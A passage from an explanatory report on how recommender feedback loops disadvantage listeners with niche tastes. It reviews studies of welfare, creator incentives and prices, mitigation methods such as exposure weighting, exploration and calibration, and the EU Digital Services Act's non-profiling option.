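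**Acquired liking.** Samsun Knight describes a model in which people's tastes respond to what a platform shows them. As recommendations become less precise, welfare first rises, because people get a break from overplayed content and time to appreciate unfamiliar content, and then falls. This supports showing Mira some pop, but not showing everybody the hits, which are the content most likely to be overplayed already.

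A change in taste also makes it unclear how to measure harm. Suppose a play of C is worth 8 to Mira and a play of A is worth 5, and after a year of recommendations the two values have swapped. Playing A instead of C makes her worse off by her old tastes but better off by her new ones. An experiment could show whether her tastes had changed, but it can't settle which tastes should count.

### Prominence or saved effort

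Fleder and Hosanagar also calculated whether their simulated users ended up with products closer to their tastes. The answer depended on the interpretation of one number in the model.

In the simulation, a product's appeal to a user is −10 times the logarithm of its distance from her tastes. In the main version, a recommendation adds 5 to this figure (the 148-fold boost described earlier). Suppose she already knows both of these products:

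| | Nearer product | Recommended product |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from her tastes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Appeal from distance alone | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Appeal including the boost | 9.2 | 10.1 |

The shopper will usually buy the recommended product. She loses about 4 units of value if the boost from the recommendation reflects only that the product was prominent and easy to click, but gains about 1 if it reflects time and effort she saved. She breaks even if about four-fifths of the boost reflects those savings.

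When recommendations only made users aware of products, or boosted them weakly, users found products closer to their tastes and the shop sold more. Users and the shop both gained more from the recommender that discounts popular products. With a strong boost, sales still rose, but people bought products farther from their tastes. Fleder and Hosanagar then counted the boost as a benefit to the user, comparing it to a shop display that saves a walk down the aisle. With that benefit included, the effect on users became positive and grew with the strength of the boost.

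The choice of interpretation largely determines whether recommendations in the simulation count as harmful. If the whole boost is a real benefit, users accept a recommendation only when it leaves them better off, so the simulation can't produce a harmful one. If none of it is, every recommendation that draws someone away from a closer product she already knew counts as harm. With actual recommendations, presumably only part of the boost is a real benefit.

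Sales rise in both cases, so sales figures can't be used to distinguish them. The extra viewing in the Netflix experiment is ambiguous for the same reason, although the extra thumbs-up ratings are some sign of real value. The simulation's welfare results are averages over all 50 users, so users far from the centre could lose even when the average user gains.

### Whether being few is the reason

Under the leader rule, fans of A lose nothing and fans of C lose 30% of their preferred plays. If the two audiences swapped sizes and C became the leader, the losses would swap too, even if Mira's taste stayed the same. The fourth step is right to that extent.

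Somebody has to lose out only when everyone must get the same item, as on a single-channel radio station.

A better reply is that people with unusual tastes also did badly before recommenders. Fletcher and colleagues note that physical shops can stock only a limited range, which creates its own popularity bias. Mira may well be better off on a service that keeps playing her A than in a town whose only record shop stocks no jazz. If so, her complaint is that the service has helped her less than it has helped fans of A, and showing that requires different evidence from showing that it has made her worse off.

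### What listeners lose when songs never come out

The catalogue has stayed fixed so far, but record companies also respond to recommenders. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, estimates how much this matters for recorded music. The method is a structural model, which uses data to estimate how each party behaves and then recalculates the outcome under a different recommender. It has three parts:

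- **Listeners** play a song for long enough to earn a royalty (30 seconds), skip it or log off. Schnidman estimates how length, tempo, energy and other features affect that choice, using 100,000 Spotify sessions from the summer of 2018.
- **The recommender** is an approximation, since Spotify keeps the real one secret. A formula predicts whether a listener will finish a song and favours songs with a high chance.
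- **Record companies** release a song if its expected revenue over three years covers its fixed cost. Those costs aren't public, so Schnidman infers them from estimated revenue and typical profit margins. The median is $1.9 million.

Schnidman then changed the recommender for 749 songs that came out in the first nine months of 2018 and reached Spotify's Top 200.

| Replacement for personalised recommendations | Songs still profitable | Consumer welfare |
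|---|---|---|
| Random songs | 501 | −1.9% |
| Songs in proportion to their share of listening | 297 | −5.3% |

The second row uses the proportional popularity rule, which left total shares unchanged in the earlier examples with a fixed catalogue. Here it does harm because many songs would no longer cover their costs, so companies wouldn't release them.

Losing 60% of the songs lowers listeners' welfare by only an estimated 5%. The welfare formula adds up a value for every available song and takes the logarithm, so each additional song matters less than the one before. If every song gave a utility of 2, a catalogue of 749 songs would score 2 + ln 749 = 8.6 and a catalogue of 297 would score 7.7, a drop of 11%. The estimated drop is smaller, probably because listeners liked the songs that disappear less than the others.

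This calculation covers a different loss from Mira's. It measures the value of the songs that remain, so the 5.3% comes from missing songs and leaves out the harm of steering people toward songs that suit them badly. Listeners in the model differ in their tastes for length and tempo, and in how readily they play or skip songs, but they all respond identically to features such as acoustic sound, so the model has no minority of jazz fans. The sample also includes only songs that reached the Top 200, which leaves out most niche music.

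The estimates have moved a great deal since Schnidman (2024) and Schnidman (2025), two earlier versions of the paper:

| Version | Welfare, random | Welfare, popularity | Fixed cost of a song | Profit margin of surviving songs, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | −4% | −16% | $80,000 | 48% |
| August 2025 | −4% | −13% | $170,000 | 40% |
| May 2026 | −1.9% | −5.3% | $1.9 million | 28% |

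Some of this reflects changes in method. The 2024 version set the fixed cost equal to the expected revenue of the worst-performing song, while later versions estimate a range of costs. The 2026 version also averages welfare over listeners with different tastes, which lowers the loss because people don't miss songs they would never have played. The inferred costs remain a weak point. They are roughly four-fifths of each song's estimated revenue, so a typical song becomes unprofitable once it loses about a fifth of that revenue, whatever it actually cost to make.

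All three versions put personalised recommendations first, random ones second and popularity last. That order deserves more confidence than the 5%.

### What creators have reason to make

Creators can also respond by making something else. In the example of the service with 80 pop listeners and 20 jazz listeners, assume that a track needs 4.5% of all plays to cover its costs and that listeners spread their plays evenly over the tracks in their style. Without a recommender, 17 pop tracks and four jazz tracks can cover their costs.

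Now suppose that everyone gives a fifth of their plays to recommended pop, spread evenly over the pop tracks. Plays are now 84% pop and 16% jazz, as in the report's opening example, which leaves room for 18 pop tracks and three jazz tracks. The catalogue still has 21 tracks, so a simple count would show no loss of variety, but one of the four jazz tracks is gone, even for jazz fans who never follow a recommendation.

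Fletcher and colleagues describe several such effects on competition between suppliers. New products are at a disadvantage in recommendations, which creates a barrier to entry and gives companies less reason to pay for developing unusual products. A blockbuster film's advantage fades within months, but in slower-moving markets a frequently recommended product could stay on top for years.

The leading supplier may then raise its price or spend less on quality. If rivals could plausibly take its place, they have a strong reason to cut prices and improve their products, since the winner gets the recommendations as well as the sales. If they couldn't, prices may rise across the whole market.

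Gaps in the data can also affect what gets made. More men than women review films on film sites, so films that appeal to women may struggle to attract an audience, and then investment. Fletcher and colleagues reason from first principles and do no modelling of their own. For simplicity, they assume a single platform that suppliers can't avoid, and they expect weaker effects where several platforms compete. They mention one possible benefit: suppliers of similar products may have to compete harder on price.

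Recommendations can also help creators. An older study by Luis Aguiar found that a place on a Spotify playlist could add almost 20 million streams to a song, worth roughly $77,000. The New Music Friday playlists substantially raised a song's chance of success, even for new artists. Spotify's editors choose the songs on those playlists, so a new song doesn't need a long history of plays to be included.

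Creators may also aim at whatever the recommender measures, which isn't always majority taste. Schnidman estimates that the recommender favours shorter songs much more strongly than listeners do, because people are more likely to finish them. The arrival of streaming and recommenders coincided with a drop of about 40 seconds in the average length of American chart hits. Recommenders may not be the main cause, since Spotify pays for each play of 30 seconds or more, which by itself rewards short songs.

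### Better matches at higher prices

In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) simulate how recommenders affect a market where sellers set their own prices. In one of their examples, many people want a travel guide to California. Some are adventurous, some have children, and some care mostly about food. The guides also differ in overall quality.

In the version without a recommender, shoppers inspect guides in random order. Each inspection takes a little effort, and shoppers stop when looking further isn't worth it. In the other version, a collaborative filter trained on a small set of imperfect ratings picks one guide for each shopper, who either buys it or starts searching. The researchers set the effort of searching so that a chosen fraction of shoppers would follow the recommendation.

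Shoppers were better off by up to 6% with the recommender, because they searched less and found products they would otherwise have missed. But sales became more concentrated in "superstar" products, and prices rose by up to 16%. A likely reason is that shoppers with a good suggestion compare fewer alternatives, so a seller loses fewer customers by charging more.

In this set-up, recommendations save shoppers effort. Shoppers can still search for themselves, so they accept a suggestion only when they expect it to be worth more than looking further. As in the second interpretation of Fleder and Hosanagar's boost, a bad recommendation can't do them much harm, and the main harm comes from higher prices. This applies more to shops than to Spotify or Netflix, where subscribers pay the same flat fee whether they choose a hit or an obscure title.

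Calvano and colleagues also tested how much of the concentration came from the feedback loop. They trained the recommender once on ratings of randomly chosen items and once on ratings that its own recommendations had generated. Training on the recommender's own output increased concentration further, but this was a secondary effect. Most of the concentration in their market would therefore remain if the service broke the loop.

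More data improved the matches but also raised prices, and eventually the higher prices hurt shoppers more than the better matches helped them. Making the service show everyone the same products lowered prices, but it worsened the matches so much that shoppers lost overall. Schnidman's popularity result also shows a loss, but that loss comes from songs that companies don't release.

The overall conclusion has changed less than Schnidman's percentages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), the first version of this work, concluded that recommenders probably leave consumers better off under reasonable model settings. *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and repeats the warnings about concentration, prices and additional data. That conclusion is about consumers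 as a whole, and we can infer little from it about a shopper whose ideal guide is one that hardly anybody else wants.

### A person, a group and a culture

Harm to Mira, harm to niche listeners and a loss of musical variety can each occur without the others, and they need different evidence.

To show that a recommender has harmed a person, researchers have to compare how well off she is with how well off she would be under a realistic alternative, such as no recommendations or better ones. Counting her plays isn't enough, because she may play a song because the service displays it prominently. A service could switch recommendations off for randomly chosen users for several months, then ask both groups how much they valued what they heard and how much effort it took to find. This would measure the average effect across users. To measure the effect on Mira herself, the service would have to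 switch her recommendations on and off repeatedly.

Showing that a group is harmed requires separate results for that group. If 90 users each gain 1 and ten each lose 5, the average user gains 0.4, which hides the ten users' losses. Researchers would also have to identify niche users from what they consumed before the recommender influenced them, or from their own descriptions of their tastes. Otherwise, a niche user who had followed recommendations for a year could be counted as mainstream. Chaney and colleagues could measure losses for individual users because they had given their simulated users fixed tastes, whereas a real service cannot observe its users' tastes.

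A loss of **cultural variety** is a change in what people make and keep available. It can happen without harming any current user, for instance if a style disappears before most people have heard it. Users can also lose without any loss of variety. Under the proportional rule, Mira plays less of what she likes, but C's total plays stay the same, so C's creator earns as much as before. Evidence of a loss of variety has to come from suppliers: how many works of each kind appear, who makes them and whether those people can afford to continue. The evidence would have to cover years rather than weeks and include a comparison that separates the recommender's effect from the effects of cheaper recording equipment or a change in fashion.

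The design in *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition* (Cai, Han and Gu, 2025) could supply some of this evidence. Cai, Han and Gu treat Britain's regulation of Amazon's recommendation algorithm as a natural experiment on the variety, quality, price and purchase of products in niche markets. They use difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed where a rule applied with how they changed where it didn't.

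## Ways of weakening the loop

A service can weaken the loop by correcting the data it learns from, changing how it ranks items, or letting users tell it what they want. In the earlier example, where half of Mira's recommendations followed overall plays and the follow rate was 0.8, track C's share of her listening fell from 100% to 64% in the first round and to 40% in the long run. The ranking caused the first drop and the data caused the second, so a service that fixes only one of them removes only part of the drift.

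### Correcting the data for exposure

*Inverse-exposure weighting* corrects for unequal exposure during training by weighting each play in inverse proportion to the item's chance of being shown. Suppose a service has shown an established track 1,000 times and got 200 plays, and has shown a new track 50 times and got 15. The new track has fewer plays but more per showing, 0.30 against 0.20. Each play of the new track gets 20 times the weight, so its 15 plays count as much as 300 plays of the established one.

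*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) was among the first papers to apply this statistical method to recommenders. In the version given by *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), the software minimises

$$\frac{1}{|U||I|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\frac{\delta(\hat y_{ui},y_{ui})}{p_{ui}},$$

where $|U|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of users and items, D is the set of recorded ratings, δ is the error in predicting a rating, and $p_{ui}$ is the chance that the data include user u's rating of item i. A rating with a 2% chance of being in the data counts 50 times, because it stands in for 49 similar ones that are missing. On average, the weighted total equals the error the software would make across all users and items.

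That result holds only if each person had some chance of coming across each item and the service has the correct figure for that chance. A service can record what it displayed, but it usually can't tell whether a friend or an advertisement had already led someone to the item. It therefore has to estimate some of the chances, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to how it estimates them. Weighting also can't help an item that nobody could have come across, because it has no plays to weight.

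Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their simulation. They report that when the recommender retrained at every step, weighting could give users more value and make users' histories less alike, but they call this result preliminary and give no figures.

The correction can also help the majority. Suppose B leads by luck, although most listeners prefer A. If the service excludes plays that came from recommendations, the rest split 60/30/10 between A, B and C, and A moves into first place. This removes the effect of luck, but the count still depends on audience size, and the service now recommends A to Mira instead of B.

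She gains more if the service corrects her own profile by building it only from tracks she chose herself. The profile then stays all C, and her listening stays at 64% C instead of falling to 40%.

Small samples are another difficulty. The new track's rate of 0.30 comes from only 50 showings, so it is uncertain by about ±0.13, compared with ±0.025 for the established track. The new track could easily be the less appealing one. Weighting magnifies this noise, since one accidental play counts as 20. A service can cap the weights, but that restores some of the established track's advantage. Showing the new track more often is a better solution. After 500 showings at the same rate, the uncertainty would be about ±0.04.

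### Showing items in order to learn

*Exploration* means showing an item partly to find out who likes it. The simplest method is to fill a few recommendation slots at random. The service then knows the exact chance each item had of being shown in those slots, which makes the weights more reliable.

Showing items at random makes recommendations worse for users. Suppose users play 20% of ordinary recommendations and 2% of random ones. If five recommendations in every hundred are random, plays per hundred fall from 20 to 19.1, a loss of 4.5%. In a catalogue of millions, most of the random showings would also give the service very little information, because they would be spread over so many items.

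Thompson sampling wastes fewer showings by exploring where play rates are uncertain. For each item, the software draws a random value from the range of plausible play rates, then ranks items by those values. Suppose the new track had got only eight plays from its 50 showings, a rate of 0.16. A service that ranked by observed rates would put it below the established track and might never show it again. With Thompson sampling, it would still rank above the established track about 23% of the time, and less often if further showings confirmed that it was weaker.

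Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They explain that ordinary experiments tend to undervalue exploration because it makes recommendations worse at first, and the benefit comes later, when more videos have found an audience. If the test and comparison groups draw on the same catalogue, the comparison group also gets those videos.

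They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the catalogue. One group had some places reserved for new and little-watched videos that resembled what the user had watched before. Once a video had enough positive responses, it lost access to those places and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues counted only the responses it received after that:

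| Positive responses after exploration | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|
| More than 100 in a week | +119% |
| More than 1,000 in a week | +59% |
| More than 10,000 in three months | +48% |
| More than 1 million in three months | +51% |
| More than 10 million in three months | +54% |

This is strong evidence that the platform had been missing videos people wanted. The gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience. But the number of very big hits rose about as much as the number of moderate successes, so exploration gave more videos a chance to become popular without clearly making viewing less concentrated.

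To test whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. Fewer people had a satisfying session each day, and the loss grew over time. The platform predicted satisfaction from survey answers. The researchers infer that a larger choice would have the opposite effect. That is plausible, but losing videos that already have an audience may matter more than gaining unproven ones.

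Another test used a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks. Positive responses to recent videos rose by 1% to 3%, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Exploration therefore doesn't always make results visibly worse, even in the short term. None of these results is reported separately for users with unusual tastes.

### Discounting hits

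A service can also lower the scores of popular items without changing its data. It can do so during training, by penalizing predictions that depend too much on popularity, or afterwards, by reordering the finished list. Lowering scores doesn't guarantee more even consumption. In the taste-map simulation, dividing scores by total sales still left consumption slightly more concentrated than it was with no recommender.

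Two small studies suggest that users may also find recommendations less useful when popular items are heavily discounted. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which 20 people judged lists with different amounts of discounting, and even a small shift toward obscure items quickly made the lists seem less useful. In a later study of 44 Last.fm users, an algorithm designed for novelty lowered the average relevance rating from 3.8 to 3.3 out of five.

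In a larger study, 382 people used a simulated hotel-booking site. They were most satisfied with the most popular hotels in low season, when every hotel had rooms. In high season, when the popular ones were full, a mixed method did best. Music tracks don't sell out, so a music service doesn't have this practical reason to recommend less popular ones.

Applying the same discount to everyone also ignores differences in taste. Fans of A would get less of the track they prefer, and Mira might get obscure tracks that suit her no better than A does.

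### Matching each user's own mix

*Calibration* adjusts the list to the individual. If 70% of what someone has played is popular and 30% obscure, the service aims for the same proportions in their recommendations. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, review 53 papers on the method, many of which match genres instead of popularity. Most reorder an existing list, in effect looking for the list L that maximises

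$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\in L}\hat w_{ui}-\lambda\sum_g p_g\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}.$$

The first sum adds up the predicted scores. The second measures the mismatch between the share $p_g$ of each category in the user's history and its share $q_g$ in the list. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the original list for this user has nine popular items and one obscure one, a mismatch of 0.154. Replacing one popular item with an obscure one reduces the mismatch to 0.028, and replacing a second reduces it to zero. If each replacement lowers the total predicted score by 0.1, the service makes the first only when λ is above 0.44 and the second only when λ is above 0.78. A service that sets λ below 0.44 would therefore leave this list unchanged, even though it uses calibration.

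Calibration should help niche users most, since their lists were the worst matched in tests by Abdollahpouri and colleagues. But a list can match the popularity of a user's past choices without matching their taste, for example by recommending obscure polka to a fan of obscure jazz.

Calibration also assumes that the history shows what the user wants. Once C has fallen to 40% of Mira's listening, a service that calibrates to her history will aim to make C 40% of her recommendations, treating the result of its earlier recommendations as her preference.

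If Mira played only recommended tracks, her listening would stay at 40% C indefinitely. At a follow rate of 0.8, she still chooses C for the other fifth of her plays, so C's share would recover slowly. If the service calibrates to her whole history, that history has to grow tenfold before C's share rises from 40% to about 62%. Calibrating only to the tracks she chose herself would avoid the problem, because those are all C.

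### Tests with real users

Researchers have rarely tried these methods on live services. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that 88% of the calibration papers relied on existing data sets and only one included a field test. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues ran that test for several months on a film streaming service (*Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, 2023). Calibrating to each viewer's mix of popular and less popular titles led people to watch more varied content, and they clicked on recommendations about as often as before.

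The result suggests that a service can reduce popularity bias without losing clicks. Success depends partly on the cutoff between popular and obscure films, because a poorly chosen one can make the intervention too weak to have a measurable effect. Clicks don't show whether viewers valued the less popular films more.

People may not notice when a recommender reduces popularity bias. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a study of 40 Spotify users in which changing the amount of popularity bias affected which tracks people added to their playlists but not how satisfied they were. In another study, with 500 participants, a well-tuned list with fewer blockbusters influenced which films people chose without seeming worse to them. Participants did not notice that the list was fairer unless the system told them.

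Many evaluations of mitigation methods don't measure the bias those methods are meant to reduce. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) found that 54% of the studies it reviewed measured only performance, such as click rates or prediction accuracy. Another 29% measured both performance and fairness, and 17% measured only fairness.

### Does the effect last?

Reordering a list changes what people consume, and the service then trains on those choices, so the benefit of reordering could grow or disappear over repeated rounds. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated this process in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, using eight personalised recommenders on four data sets of films, music and shopping.

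In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, usually close to four out of five. The recommenders then retrained. The researchers compared the plain recommenders with versions that reordered the lists, either by calibrating popularity or by using xQuAD, which promotes items outside the most popular group. That group was the smallest set of items that together accounted for 80% of all interactions.

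On the larger MovieLens data set, xQuAD and calibration both kept the average popularity of recommended films lower throughout the 50 rounds, but they needed strong settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) to make a notable difference. On Epinions, a shopping data set where users had rated a much smaller share of the items, the effect was sometimes quite small even at those settings. xQuAD was often better than calibration at bringing in obscure items.

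One possible reason is that the simulated users never chose anything for themselves, so calibration increasingly followed the recommender's own output. By the last round, recommendations supplied about a third of the average user's ratings on MovieLens and nearly 60% on Epinions. xQuAD's definition of popular items doesn't depend on an individual's history in the same way.

The random choices also bias the results in favour of the interventions. Simulated users were as likely to accept an obscure item as a hit, and liked almost everything, while real users might ignore the obscure items. The reordering also continued in every round, so the simulation shows that it keeps working while the service uses it, but not whether its effects would last after the service stopped.

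### A boost that outlasted its campaign

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied what happened after a service stopped intervening. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a week-long campaign to get people to sleep. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed.

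The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive a boost for these videos, and the researchers analysed 100,000 of those users and 100,000 users without the boost. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software raised the videos' ranking scores until one appeared in the user's feed, then stopped. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal.

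Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. In their account, the platform had shown some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, the recommender updated its estimate of what these people wanted, and the new recommendations kept them watching. The same could happen with Mira, who has never had a chance to try track D. Boosting it to her just once might reveal that she likes it, even though years of ordinary listening data had not.

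The increase in use is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Celebrity videos made up 2.03% of recommendations in the comparison group and about 2.04% in the boosted group over the following eight weeks. That difference seems too small to explain the increase. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, since users became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category. A change in users' own habits could produce some of this pattern.

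They also expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are within the margin of error.

Even if the explanation is right, exploration doesn't necessarily move people toward niche content. Games, anime and sport gained a larger share of recommendations after the campaign, while music, art and books lost some. A temporary boost can have lasting effects, but their direction depends on the new data.

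### Asking users directly

Mira could tell the service that she likes C or wants fewer hits. Her instruction doesn't depend on play counts, so the feedback loop can't gradually weaken it.

How much an instruction helps depends on what it controls. At a follow rate of 0.8, fixing Mira's profile as all C would keep C at 64% of her listening. If the setting also replaced the recommendations based on overall plays, she would hear only C. A genre preference has a further limit, because a service could respond to a request for jazz by playing the most popular jazz. That would help a listener with mainstream jazz tastes more than one who likes obscure jazz.

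Another option is to let users choose between recommenders. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which people could switch from a general recommender to one that covered a single niche genre. Both niche consumers and suppliers of niche items benefited.

Controls take effort to use, and many users may not bother, just as music listeners rarely press "like". People also can't ask for something they don't know exists. Mira can protect her taste for C by stating it, but she needs some exploration, or luck, to find D.

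### An option without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that doesn't use profiling, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests.

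The article does not specify what should replace the profile, and the British-Polish Chamber of Commerce notes that platforms can decide this for themselves. They could show the newest items, posts from accounts the user follows, an editor's selection or the most popular items overall.

Recommending tracks in proportion to everyone's plays could make Mira's drift worse. If her follow rate stayed at 0.8, switching to this method from the half-personalised service would lower C's long-run share of her listening from 40% to 28%. But she might ignore more of the recommendations if they suited her less. If her follow rate fell below about two-thirds, C's share would rise above 40%, and at a follow rate of 0.3 it would be 73%.

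In August 2023, TikTok said that European users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Meta said that people on Facebook and Instagram would have the option to view Stories and Reels only from accounts they followed, with the newest first. Meta's version doesn't rely directly on popularity as TikTok's does, although users may have found the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

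Replacing a most-read list with recommendations based on article content may weaken the loop. In *What Drives Readership?*, Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues (2022) studied the website of the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* for two weeks as it introduced such recommendations. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that while the site still recommended its most-read articles, anonymous visitors read mainly popular news and subscribers spread their reading more evenly. The new recommendations appeared to reduce anonymous visitors' concentration on popular articles, but two major public events during the study also affected the news and may explain part of the change.

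Content matching can work without a user profile if it uses only the item currently on screen. Someone listening to an obscure jazz record could get others that sound similar, regardless of what she had played before or how few people had played those records.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Act could matter more for the default recommender. They require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those arising from the design of their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A drift toward majority taste that gives a jazz fan too much pop may not count as a systemic risk, since the law is concerned with harms such as threats to fundamental rights.
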